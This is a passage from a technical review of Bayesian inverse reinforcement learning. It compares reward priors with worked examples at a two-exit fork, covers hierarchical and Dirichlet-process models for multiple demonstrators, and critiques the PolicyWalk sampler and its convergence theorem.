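A uniform prior needs endpoints. If the observer assumes a fixed β, choosing the endpoints also implies an assumption about how often the agent errs, because the agent's choices depend on β multiplied by the difference in reward.

Suppose an observer at the fork cautiously allows rewards from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1. B's reward is 2, the middle of the range, and β stays at 5. Apart from the units, this observer reaches the same conclusions as one who keeps the original range and raises β to 20. The table compares three widths, each with five evenly spaced candidates. Its middle column shows how often the observer expects the agent to choose the better exit, counting a tie as half right.

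| Range of θ, with β = 5 | Better exit chosen | Mean of θ after one A, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 56% | 0.540 |
| 0 to 1 | 74% | 0.659 |
| 0 to 4 | 89% | 0.737 |

With a wider range, the observer assumes the agent is more reliable and so draws stronger conclusions from each choice, even though a wider range looks like a weaker assumption.

Ramachandran and Amir's proof that sampling is fast requires Rmax to shrink in proportion to 1/N as the number of states N grows. Shrinking Rmax changes the posterior unless β rises to compensate. They say the requirement is no real restriction, because the observer can multiply the mean reward function by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy. That is true, but the multiplication doesn't undo the change in the posterior. With 1,000 states, an Rmax of 1/1,000, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, every Q-value lies between −0.01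 and 0.01. One observed choice between two actions can then change the odds between any two reward functions by at most 2%, so the observer would need a very long record to learn much.

Partly for this reason, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis replaced their independent Beta priors with a Dirichlet prior in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011). The Dirichlet distribution generalises the Beta to several non-negative quantities that add up to 1. Because the total reward is fixed, it is impossible to double every reward and halve β, which clearly separates the reward function from β.

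Ramachandran and Amir suggest trying the constant prior P(R) = 1 over all reward functions, so that the observer need not choose a range. This prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite. An improper prior can still give a proper posterior, but not in their set-up. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state leaves the behaviour, and therefore a normalised likelihood, unchanged. The posterior is thus flat along a line of infinite length, and no amount of data can give it a finite total. This problem does not arise at the fork, but only because the value of B is known. Even there, the observer has no proper posterior until the agent has taken each exit at least once. If the agent has only chosen A, the unnormalised posterior density levels off at a positive height as θ grows, so the area under it is infinite.

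### The fork under four priors

The fork shows how much the shape of the prior matters when the range and β stay the same. The observer again divides each prior into five bins, β is 5, and the agent always takes A.

| Prior | Mean of θ before | After 1 A | After 3 As | After 10 As |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.659 | 0.784 | 0.872 |
| Arcsine | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.830 | 0.886 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.500 | 0.609 | 0.723 | 0.844 |
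| Beta(1, 3) | 0.260 | 0.392 | 0.596 | 0.787 |

After one choice, the observers disagree about which exit is better. Three of them estimate that A is worth more than 0.5. The fourth, with the Beta(1, 3) prior, estimates 0.392, so an apprentice with this prior would take B after watching the demonstrator take A.

The apprentice's inference is sound if the prior describes the forks that the agent actually meets. Among 1,000 forks with values of θ drawn from the Beta(1, 3) prior, A is better than B in 64, worse in 784 and equal in 152. With β = 5, the agent takes A in about 48 of the forks where A is better and about 138 of those where it is worse. Because A is so rarely better, most of the agent's choices of A are errors, leaving ties aside.

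After one more choice of A, the sceptical observer prefers A too, but the four estimates still differ considerably. The gap between the highest and lowest means is 0.240 before any data, widens to 0.314 after one choice, then narrows to 0.234 after three and 0.099 after ten. After 30 choices, all four means lie between 0.895 and 0.900.

The early widening happens because the arcsine observer reacts most strongly to the first choice. For any prior, the change in the mean after one choice of A is

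(covariance of θ and P(A | θ)) / P(A)

At the fork, P(A) is 1/2 under any symmetric prior, so the change is twice the covariance. The covariance is larger when more of the prior lies far from 0.5, where the agent's choices are most predictable. Under the arcsine prior, θ has a standard deviation of 0.33 and the first choice raises its mean by 0.206. The figures are 0.28 and 0.159 under the uniform prior, and 0.23 and 0.109 under Beta(2, 2).

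The arcsine observer initially believed that A was probably either very good or very bad. Seeing A chosen once makes "very bad" unlikely and moves most of the probability to "very good". The posterior probability of θ = 0.9 is 0.52, compared with 0.35 under the uniform prior. If A is a moderate exit, the arcsine prior leads the observer to infer too much from one choice.

The next table gives the expected squared error of the posterior mean after one choice, for each prior and each true value of θ. The agent may take either exit.

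| Prior | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.088 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.088 |
| Arcsine | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.077 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.105 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.105 |
| Beta(1, 3) | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.047 | 0.133 | 0.283 |

The arcsine prior beats the uniform prior only when the true value is at one of the ends. Beta(1, 3) is by far the best when A is poor and by far the worst when A is good. The uniform prior is never the best of the four, but its largest error is not much larger than the arcsine prior's. This is a fair argument for using it when the observer doesn't know what to expect.

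The choice of prior affects the estimate of how good A is for longer than it affects the conclusion about whether A is better than B. Each choice of A multiplies the odds of θ = 0.9 against θ = 0.1 by 7.4, but multiplies the odds of θ = 0.9 against θ = 0.7 by only 1.2. Under Beta(1, 3), θ = 0.7 starts out seven times as probable as θ = 0.9, and it takes 11 choices of A for θ = 0.9 to become the more probable of the two. This matters to someone who wants to measure the reward, though an apprentice who is only choosing between these two exits can ignore it.

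An observer whose prior has a low mean can still learn quickly. Beta(0.05, 0.5), the prior with many poor states and a few goals, starts with an even lower mean of 0.168. After one choice of A the mean is 0.369, still below B and below the Beta(1, 3) observer's estimate. After three it is 0.795, which is higher than under the uniform prior, and after ten it is 0.884. Once the evidence has ruled out the low values, the estimate depends on how the prior divides probability among the high ones, and this prior puts more probability on 0.9 than on 0.7. A person who expects goals to be rare but valuable should likewise be doubtful at first and then quickly convinced.

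### No highest point, and no shortcut by counting

On a continuous range, the arcsine prior leaves the MAP estimate undefined. The prior's density is infinite at both ends, and a Boltzmann likelihood is never exactly zero, so the posterior density is also infinite at both ends, whatever the agent does. The posterior therefore has no single highest point. After 100 choices of A, the posterior probability that θ is near 0 is negligible, but the density at 0 is still infinite.

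The five-bin version avoids this because each bin has a finite probability, and its MAP estimate after one choice of A is 0.9. A program that searches a continuous range for the maximum would move towards one end, and which end could depend on its starting point. With N states, the density is infinite at each of the 2^N combinations of extreme rewards. The same happens with any Beta prior whose parameters are both below 1, including those that describe planning problems best.

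The posterior mean avoids this problem because the area under the curve near each end is small, even though the curve is infinitely high there. The mean of θ also doesn't depend on which variable the observer uses to express the same belief. The arcsine prior is flat when expressed in terms of the angle φ, where θ = sin²φ. If the agent takes A once and B once, the MAP estimate on the φ scale is π/4, which corresponds to θ = 0.5, but there is still no MAP estimate on the θ scale. The mean of θ is 0.5 on either scale.

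People often choose Beta priors for convenience, because the Beta is conjugate to counts of successes and failures. A prior is conjugate to a likelihood when the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior. Suppose x is the probability of success, with a Beta(a, b) prior, and the observer sees n successes and m failures. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1) × xⁿ (1 − x)ᵐ = x^(a+n−1) (1 − x)^(b+m−1)

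which is Beta(a + n, b + m) once we rescale it. The update only requires adding the counts to the parameters.

Adding the counts does not work at the fork, because θ is a reward and the probability of taking A is 1/(1 + exp(−β(θ − 0.5))). Multiplying a Beta density by this expression does not give another Beta density. An observer who added the counts anyway would be treating θ as the probability of choosing A. With a uniform prior and three choices of A, they would get a mean of 0.8 for any value of β. This is close to the correct mean of 0.784 at β = 5, but at β = 1 the correct mean is 0.613.

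*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses a Gaussian prior on reward parameters and notes that, as in Bayesian logistic regression, the posterior has no closed form. The fork is itself a logistic regression with one unknown.

The observer can use a conjugate prior for the fork by putting a Beta distribution on p, the probability of taking A, and then converting it into a distribution for θ. If p is initially uniform between 0 and 1, ten choices of A turn its distribution into Beta(11, 1), and the mean of θ is 1.09. The arithmetic is easy, but this prior no longer places an upper limit on rewards. It also does not extend to a larger environment, where one state's reward affects the action probabilities in many others, so the observer cannot update each probability separately.

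### What experiments have tested

Searches of the preprint literature turned up no experiment that compares a uniform prior on rewards with a non-uniform Beta prior, so the evidence on this choice is indirect. Ramachandran and Amir never tested the Beta prior they proposed. In their main experiment, the true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution, and the observer used a uniform prior. This observer still recovered rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm did on problems with 10 to 1,000 states. A second experiment, on adventure games, compared the uniform and Gaussian priors with one that links neighbouring states.

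In their 2011 experiments, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used a separate Beta(1, 1) prior for each reward. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, so the experiments did not test a differently shaped prior on the rewards. Their prior on β was Gamma(1, 1), which has a mean of 1.

The experiments used two kinds of environment. In the first, each of four actions led to a different quarter of the states, and these quarters could overlap. In the second, a maze, each move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The results are averages over 100 randomly generated environments, each with a demonstration from a Boltzmann-rational agent. The score was the value a policy lost under the demonstrator's true reward function, summed over all starting states.

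They tried two versions of their own method. The basic version consistently did better than the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. The second version used the conjugacy of the Beta prior to simplify one step of the calculation. In their model, the agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, with an unknown probability of receiving 1. If the observer could see these rewards, it could update the Beta prior by counting the 0s and 1s. Because it cannot, the method generates an imagined sequence of rewards, updates the counts, and then checks the resulting reward function against the agent's actions in the usual way. This version did well less consistently than the basic one, which the researchers attributed to having to estimate the rewards too.

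Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis offer only a "belief" that the 2007 method did badly because of its "very restrictive prior". This is hard to read as evidence against a uniform reward prior, because they used one in their own method. They do not say which reward prior they gave the older method. They also report that the older method's starting point mattered most. They started it from the solution of Ng and Russell's algorithm and it improved on that only slightly, so its results reveal little about the prior.

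Their printed algorithm also contains a mistake that affects the prior. The sampler proposes new values of the rewards and β by drawing them from the prior, so the acceptance step should compare only likelihoods. The printed version also divides each likelihood by the prior density, which would cancel the prior. This makes no difference to uniform rewards, but it would replace the Gamma prior on β with a flat one over all positive numbers. The formulas in the text imply the correct rule, so the researchers' code may have been right.

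Ellis and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they tested two priors on their terrain-learning robot in simulation. Each of the three terrain weights could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, giving 64 reward functions. The uniform prior excluded the four with three equal weights, because they make any demonstration look optimal, and gave the other 60 equal probability. The other prior, a Dirichlet, favoured some terrains over others. A person drove the robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. The researchers then tested the robot on three routes with mud, with five runs for each prior on each route.

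| Prior | Weight of grass | Weight of mud | Share of time in mud, by route | Path length, by route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −0.258 | −0.687 | 0.209, 0, 0 | 335.8, 436.0, 454.6 |
| Dirichlet | −0.687 | −1.253 | 0.062, 0, 0 | 343.4, 431.0, 492.6 |

Asphalt had a weight of 1 under both priors. On the first route, the robot spent less than a third as much time in mud with the Dirichlet prior as with the other prior. On the other two routes, it avoided mud completely with either prior, although it took a longer path on the third with the Dirichlet prior.

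This shows that correct information in a prior can help, but not whether a Beta shape is better than a uniform one. The Dirichlet parameters were all above 1, so the prior lacked the peaks at the extremes that Ramachandran and Amir proposed. The paper does not give the parameters' values, and the significance tests it reports in detail compare the Dirichlet version with an older method, not the uniform version.

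The uniform version's weight for mud also came from the prior, since no demonstration involved mud. The weight is below −0.5, the midpoint of the allowed range, because equal weights were excluded. If asphalt has a weight of 1, grass and mud cannot both be 1 too, which lowers the average for mud. The robot treated mud as worse than asphalt because asphalt's weight was at the top of the range, while the default weight for an unknown terrain was near the middle.

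## Priors that link states or are learned from many demonstrators

A uniform or Beta prior usually treats the rewards of different states as independent. Under such a prior, learning that one café on a street is excellent doesn't raise an observer's expectations of the café next door. Other priors link states or demonstrators, so that evidence about one changes estimates for the others.

### Small rewards

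When most states have negligible rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior. Both still treat states separately, but they pull every reward towards zero. Their densities for a reward r are

Gaussian: exp(−r²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

Laplace: exp(−|r|/2σ) / 4σ

where a larger σ allows larger rewards. (The 2007 paper prints 2σ instead of 4σ in the Laplace formula, which gives a total probability of 2. The constant cancels when an observer compares two reward functions.)

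The Gaussian prior penalises the square of each reward, so it penalises one large reward more than several smaller ones with the same total. With σ = 1, a reward of 1 in each of two states has 2.7 times the prior density of a reward of 2 in one state and 0 in the other. The Laplace prior penalises the absolute value and gives both the same density, so it suits an agent with a few strong interests. It also links Ng and Russell's algorithm to a MAP estimate.

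Pulling rewards towards zero also sets their baseline, which the observer cannot infer from behaviour. Suppose the observer at the fork knows neither exit's reward and gives both the same Gaussian prior, centred on zero. The agent's choices are evidence only about the difference between the two rewards, so the posterior means are always equal and opposite. If the agent keeps taking A, the observer estimates that B has a negative reward, even if the agent likes both exits.

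### Neighbouring states

The Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, links states directly. Ramachandran and Amir use it for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state is described by a list of yes/no facts, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact. Neighbours probably have similar rewards, because most facts don't matter most of the time. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked.

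The paper prints the prior as

P(R) = (1/Z) exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and Z is a normaliser. J sets the strength of the link, and H shifts all the rewards up or down. With this sign, a positive J does the opposite of what the argument needs. If J = 1 and H = 0, two neighbours with rewards of 1 and −1 are 7.4 times as probable as two neighbours that both have a reward of 1. Physicists normally write the coupling term with a plus sign, so that a positive J favours agreement. The paper never states the sign of J. A negative J would give the intended prior, and so would removing the minus sign.

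The sign of a link determines whether evidence that one state is valuable raises or lowers the estimate for another. Suppose there is another exit, A′, next to A, which the agent has had no chance to use. With a separate uniform prior for each exit, the observer's estimate for A′ stays at 0.5 after the agent takes A. If the observer instead gives A′ a 50% chance of having the same value as A, and otherwise treats the two as unrelated, one choice of A raises the estimate for A′ to 0.579. If the observer gets the sign wrong, and gives A′ a 50% chance of being as far below 0.5 as A is above it, the same choice lowers the estimate to 0.421.

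Even with the right sign, the Ising prior depends on the product of neighbouring states' rewards, not just their similarity. Two neighbours that both have reward 1 are therefore more probable than two that both have reward 0, although the rewards match in each pair. A prior that penalised the squared difference (R(s) − R(s′))² would make the two pairs equally probable.

Ramachandran and Amir compared the Ising prior with uniform and Gaussian priors in adventure games, the only comparison of priors in their paper. They filled dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge and measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards in games with 10 to 1,000 states. They report that the Ising prior did "significantly better", but the text does not give the number of games, the size of the improvement or the values of J and H. They chose adventure games because neighbouring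 states there should have related rewards, so the result supports linking neighbours where such a relationship is expected, but not in general. They did not report how well an apprentice would act on the inferred rewards.

### Rewards as a smooth function of features

In many problems, states resemble each other because of their features, not because they are neighbours. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, here from a state's features to its reward. The rewards of any set of states have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly each pair is linked. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use the kernel

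k(x, x′) = v exp(−½ Σᵢ λᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

where x and x′ are the features of two states and v is the variance of the rewards. The weight λᵢ determines how much feature i matters. If λᵢ is zero, states that differ only in that feature have the same reward.

For example, if there is a single feature with a weight of 1 and one state has a reward of 1, the prior predicts a reward of 0.61 for a state whose feature differs by 1 and 0.01 for a state whose feature differs by 3. The prediction returns to the prior mean of zero far from any evidence.

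The method infers the weights λ from the demonstrations too, so the observer doesn't have to say in advance which features matter. It searches for the most probable combination of rewards and kernel settings, which makes it a MAP method. Without a further prior on the kernel settings, the search would return the all-zero reward, because the density rises to infinity as the variance and all the rewards shrink towards zero together. This further prior also favours having few relevant features.

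They tested the method on 32 × 32 grids scattered with coloured objects. Being near an object of the first colour was bad, unless an object of the second colour was also close, in which case it was good. No weighted sum of the distances to the two colours can express this rule. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the method learned rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward function. The rewards also worked well in grids with new layouts. A linear maximum entropy method did worse because it couldn't represent the rule. Giving it a Laplace prior helped, but it still did worse.

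In a driving simulation, the task was to go fast except near police cars. When the features took discrete values, the Gaussian process did only modestly better than earlier methods on the original roads, but much better on new roads. It did about as well with human demonstrations as with simulated ones. Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and that they would expect both kinds of method to perform similarly if someone had already found features that add up to the reward. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the smoothness prior and how much from the richer set of possible rewards.

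### A fixed total

A Dirichlet prior links all the states at once by dividing a fixed total reward among them. For N states, its density is

P(R) ∝ R(s₁)^(a₁−1) × … × R(s_N)^(a_N−1)

where the rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. If all the parameters a are well below 1, a few states usually hold most of the total.

If the prior fixes the total reward, more reward in one state means less for the others. Suppose the observer at the fork doesn't know B's value, but knows that A and B add up to 1. If the five candidate values of A are equally probable, seeing one choice of A raises the mean estimate of A's value to 0.715 instead of 0.659, because the choice is now also evidence that B is worth less.

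*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* uses this prior partly to separate the reward function from β, but the separation is incomplete. An agent with β = 5 that values the exits at 0.9 and 0.1 behaves exactly like one with β = 10 that values them at 0.7 and 0.3, and both pairs of values add up to 1. More generally, in a continuing environment, shrinking all the rewards towards their average and raising β to compensate changes neither the total reward across states nor the behaviour. The prior on β therefore still affects how unequal the inferred rewards are.

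### When demonstrators want different things

So far, every demonstration has come from an agent with the same reward function, so the observer could multiply all the likelihoods together. This fails if the agents want different things. Suppose two agents each visit the fork three times, and one always takes A while the other always takes B. With separate uniform priors, the means of θ are 0.784 for the first agent and 0.216 for the second. If the observer multiplies all six likelihoods together, the mean is 0.5 and the most probable explanation is that both agents are indifferent. More data makes the observer more confident in this wrong answer for both agents, and after 30 visits by each, it is more than 99% sure that A is worth 0.5.

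Inferring a separate reward function for each agent avoids the mistake but wastes evidence if the agents are alike. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that the agents' reward functions come from a common population, and the observer has to learn about both the population and each agent.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* sets out such a model in three steps:

1. Draw a population distribution ψ over reward functions from a hyperprior, which is a prior over priors. Draw a distribution over β in the same way.
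2. For each task m, draw a reward function Rₘ and a value of β from these distributions.
3. Let a Boltzmann-rational agent with that reward function and β produce the demonstration Dₘ.

A task here can be a new goal for the same agent or a different agent with its own preferences. Leaving out β for brevity, the posterior is

P(ψ, R₁, …, R_M | D₁, …, D_M) ∝ P(ψ) × P(R₁ | ψ) P(D₁ | R₁) × … × P(R_M | ψ) P(D_M | R_M)

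The prior on rewards now appears once per task because each of the M reward functions needs its own prior. Repeating it would be a mistake if all the demonstrations shared one reward function. The hyperprior appears only once.

An observer can use the choices of earlier agents as evidence when setting the prior for a new one. Suppose the agents at the fork come either from a population with the Beta(1, 3) distribution, in which A is usually poor, or from one with the Beta(3, 1) distribution, in which A is usually good. The observer thinks the two are equally probable. Five agents then visit the fork once each, and four take A while one takes B. The probability of the second population rises from 0.5 to 0.96, and the observer's estimate of θ for a sixth agent, who has not yet chosen, rises from 0.5 to 0.72.

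Learning the prior from all five agents can mislead the observer about the one who took B. Judged alone, this agent would have an estimated θ of 0.316. The other four raise the estimate to 0.591, so the observer thinks that the only agent who chose B probably prefers A. That inference is sensible if the five are random members of one population, because most choices of B would then be errors, but it is a bad one if this agent is unlike the rest. More evidence can still correct the mistake. Ten choices of B would lower the estimate to 0.213 or less, even if the observer were certain that the agent came from the second population.

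The simplest algorithm in the paper draws a population, along with a reward function and a β for each task, and weights each complete draw by the probability of all the demonstrations. The printed version mistakenly draws the reward functions from the distribution over policies, as the model's equations show. A draw that fits 19 tasks well and the twentieth badly gets little weight, so the algorithm needs a great many draws. The researchers also used an MCMC sampler.

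The researchers tested the MCMC version on randomly generated environments with up to 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration per task. A model that assumed one reward function for all the tasks slowly got worse as the number of tasks grew. The hierarchical model improved, since each new task added evidence about the population. However, they had drawn the tasks from a hierarchical model of the same kind, so the model's assumption about the population was true by construction.

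The paper also offers a method that doesn't need the Boltzmann rule. The observer first infers a posterior over the agent's policy, then puts a prior on how far the policy falls short of the best possible one. For each possible shortfall, the observer spreads probability over the reward functions under which the policy loses less than that amount. The researchers consider this prior more natural than one on β because it directly describes the agent's performance. With long demonstrations on a simple five-state chain, this method worked better than the first algorithm, which converged slowly.

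### Sorting demonstrators into groups

A shared population prior assumes that agents' reward functions are similar on average, but as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note, it does not group trajectories that come from the same reward function. A mixture model does group them. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes the two usual cases. If the observer knows how many reward functions there are, the model uses one cluster of trajectories for each. If the observer doesn't know, a Dirichlet process lets the number of clusters depend on the data.

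Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a Dirichlet process. Each trajectory either joins an existing group or starts a new one. Given the assignments of the others, the probabilities are

P(join group k) ∝ nₖ × P(D | Rₖ)

P(start a new group) ∝ α × P(D | R_new)

where nₖ is the number of other trajectories in group k, and R_new is a fresh draw from an ordinary prior on rewards, called the base prior. The concentration parameter α controls how readily new groups form. Their sampler alternates between reassigning trajectories and adjusting each group's reward function.

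At the fork, with α = 1 and a uniform base prior, the prior probability that two agents belong to the same group, and so share a reward function, is 0.50. If one agent takes A once and the other takes B once, the probability that their reward functions differ rises only to 0.59. If one takes A three times and the other takes B three times, it rises to 0.90. If both take A three times, the probability that they share a reward function is 0.68.

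The grouping also supplies a prior for the next demonstrator. After M trajectories, Choi and Kim assign the new demonstrator the reward function of group k with probability nₖ/(M + α), and a fresh draw from the base prior with probability α/(M + α). The observer can therefore quickly recognise a demonstrator who shares an existing group's reward function, while still allowing for a new one.

They tested this on a simulated motorway with three kinds of driver. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one in the left lane and one in the right, while the third drove more slowly and tried to hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives the averages over ten data sets.

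| Method | Value lost | Groups found | Value lost for a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inference for each trajectory | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| Fixed limit of 3 groups | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| Fixed limit of 6 groups | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform base prior | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, Gaussian base prior | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

The method with a fixed limit did worst when the limit was exactly right, because its search got stuck in poor solutions and often merged two drivers. It did worse than not grouping at all. The loss in value was nearly the same under the uniform and Gaussian base priors, with differences smaller than the standard errors, so here the policies depended much more on grouping than on the shape of the reward prior.

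Grouping did not help when there was little data. In a gridworld with three reward functions, Choi and Kim found that with only a few trajectories per agent, the groups were unreliable and the policies were about as good as those from separate inference. On the video game *Mario Bros*, with three trajectories from each of four players, the method sorted the trajectories into five groups. It put one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert's, and split the trajectories of the player who hunted enemies across two groups with similar rewards.

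A demonstrator can also change goals partway through a trajectory. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the observations into smaller sets, so that a simple reward function can explain each one. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, object that Dirichlet process mixtures tend to create redundant groups and switch rapidly between them, which makes the results hard to interpret. They let the researcher fix the number of goals and model the switches as a Markov chain, in which the next goal depends only on the current one. This gives up one advantage of the Dirichlet process, which is that it infers the number of goals from the data, but a biologist may have good reasons to ask whether two or three goals describe a mouse's behaviour.

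### A parallel sampler

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) builds on Choi and Kim's model and spreads the computation across several processors. It uses Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that updates one subset of the unknowns at a time while holding the rest fixed. Each sweep reassigns every trajectory to a group, then proposes a small random change to each group's reward weights. The base prior is Gaussian, and α and β are both 5.

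The test environment was a 10 × 10 grid of coloured objects with 16 features. Each type of agent supplied ten trajectories of 20 steps. The researchers scored the inferred groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 for a random grouping. With two types of agent, a run of 500 sweeps on a single processor took 134 seconds and scored 1.000. With α = 5 and 20 trajectories, the prior expects about 8.5 groups, so the data had outweighed a prior that strongly favoured too many. However, a run of 300 sweeps found three groups and scored 0.458.

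The method grouped the agents correctly but inferred their reward weights poorly. With the weight vectors scaled to length 1, the average distance between the true and inferred weights was 1.355. Perpendicular vectors of that length are 1.414 apart, so the inferred weights had almost no relation to the true ones. A baseline that fitted one reward function to all the agents had a smaller error, 1.194. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method recovered the relevant weights accurately.

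With three types, the score fell to 0.58 on the default grid and 0.48 on a second grid. The paper reports that the sampler found three groups in every run, but also that on the second grid it found them only briefly and then kept merging two of them. The default grid contained no blue objects, so an agent that liked blue and disliked red could only avoid red, and its behaviour overlapped with that of the agent that liked black. Changing α did not help.

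The parallel version splits the trajectories among several workers, which each run a sweep on their share before merging the results. The researchers timed runs of 100 sweeps with two types of agent.

| Workers | Seconds | Speed-up | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 2.76 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 4.24 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.58 | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 4.00 | 0.035 |

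The sampler was fastest with eight workers, but the groups it found were then close to random. The merging step treats two workers' groups as the same only if their weights agree to within a millionth. Since each worker changes the weights at random, the program soon counts one group as several, and with 16 workers it counted 16 to 18 groups. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose having a single process update all the weights and send them back to the workers. Until someone tests that, the useful speed-up in this experiment is the 2.76-fold gain from two workers.

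### How alike are the demonstrators?

Learning a prior from other demonstrators helps most when each one supplies too little data to infer their reward function separately, but together they supply enough to show what they have in common. With a great deal of data per person, separate inference would give nearly the same answers without assuming that the demonstrators are similar. The learned prior also helps less when each person supplies so little data that the observer cannot tell who resembles whom, as in Choi and Kim's gridworld.

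An observer that learns a prior must still choose another prior to start from. At the fork, the hierarchical observer considered only two populations, and would have reached other conclusions from a different pair. In a Dirichlet process, the choice of α affects how many groups the observer expects before seeing the data. For 20 trajectories, the expected number is 3.6 if α is 1 and 8.5 if α is 5. These assumptions usually matter less as the number of demonstrators grows, whereas a wrong prior on a single agent's rewards can only be corrected by more data from that agent.

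We can learn little from the experiments about how alike real people are. In most of them, the researchers generated the agents from a shared population or a few distinct types, and the *Mario Bros* players each followed a distinct style. Drivers in recorded traffic may instead vary continuously, without forming clear groups. For such drivers, a hierarchical model with a broad population seems safer than a mixture, provided the observer checks whether there is enough data on people with unusual choices to outweigh the prior.

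## Computing the posterior when rewards are many

The fork has one unknown reward with five candidate values, so the observer can write the whole posterior as a five-row table. If each of 100 states has an unknown reward with five candidate values, the table needs 5¹⁰⁰ rows, about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

Each row would also take a lot of computation to fill in. At the fork, θ is the Q-value of taking A. In a larger environment, each Q-value depends on the best Q-values in the next states, so the observer has to solve the Bellman equation for all the Q-values together, once for each candidate reward function. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a method may have to solve this planning problem thousands of times.

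### PolicyWalk

MCMC avoids the table. It makes a small random change to the current reward function, decides whether to keep the change, and repeats. The decision rule ensures that, in the long run, the chain visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited reward functions approaches the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir call their version PolicyWalk:

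1. Pick a random reward function R on a grid with spacing δ, and solve the planning problem once to find its optimal policy π.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function R′ on the grid.
3. Calculate the Q-values of following π under R′. If no action in any state beats the one π chooses, π is still optimal. Otherwise, improve π until it is.
4. Move to R′ with probability min(1, P(R′ | D) / P(R | D)). If the move fails, stay at R and count it again.

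Step 3 saves most of the computation. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so if one state's reward rises by δ, the value of every state rises by δ times the expected discounted number of visits to the changed state. When the optimal policy changes, it usually changes only slightly, so a few rounds of policy improvement starting from π will find the new one.

Suppose the agent at the fork has taken A once and the prior is uniform. A chain at θ = 0.5 always accepts a move to 0.7. From 0.7 it accepts a move back with probability 0.500/0.731, or about 0.68. It therefore spends 1.46 times as long at 0.7 as at 0.5, which is the ratio of the two posterior probabilities.

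### A theorem about speed

A chain is useful only if its samples stop depending on its starting point within a reasonable time. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N² log(1/ε) if Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

The proof uses a general result about densities whose logarithm is nearly concave, roughly meaning that they have a single hill. For a fixed policy, the logarithm of the paper's posterior is linear in the rewards. But the optimal Q-value is the largest over all policies, which makes the logarithm bend the wrong way. The proof limits this departure from concavity to

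b = 2βN Rmax / (1 − γ)

and the number of steps grows with exp(2b). If Rmax is 1/N, b no longer depends on N, which gives the theorem. It is still not small. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, b is 20 and exp(2b) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The theorem treats this factor as a constant, so it offers no practical guidance on how long to run the chain.

The formula for b also uses the number of states, N, where it should use the number of observations, k. The logarithm of the posterior is a sum over observed actions, but the proof bounds it as if there were one term per state. With ten observations per state and Rmax set to 1/N, b would be 200 instead of 20.

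To repair the theorem, Rmax must shrink in proportion to 1/k, which limits what the observer can learn. If Rmax is 1/k, the k Q-values in the sum add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). With the same β and γ, the log odds between any two reward functions then cannot exceed 20, however many actions the observer has seen. Restoring the normaliser changes this limit but does not remove it.

Multiplying the mean reward by a constant afterwards does not recover the lost evidence, as the comparison of reward ranges at the fork showed. Raising β would recover it, but would also restore the old bound on the number of steps, because b depends on β multiplied by Rmax. The theorem therefore covers only posteriors on which the data have a limited effect.

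### Where the prior enters

The acceptance ratio in step 4 has two factors:

[P(D | R′) / P(D | R)] × [P(R′) / P(R)]

With a uniform prior, the second factor is 1 inside the allowed range and 0 outside it. The chain must still propose steps outside the range, reject them and count the current reward function again. Proposing only neighbours inside the range to save time would halve the weight of the two end values at the fork relative to the others, and the mean after one choice of A would be 0.622.

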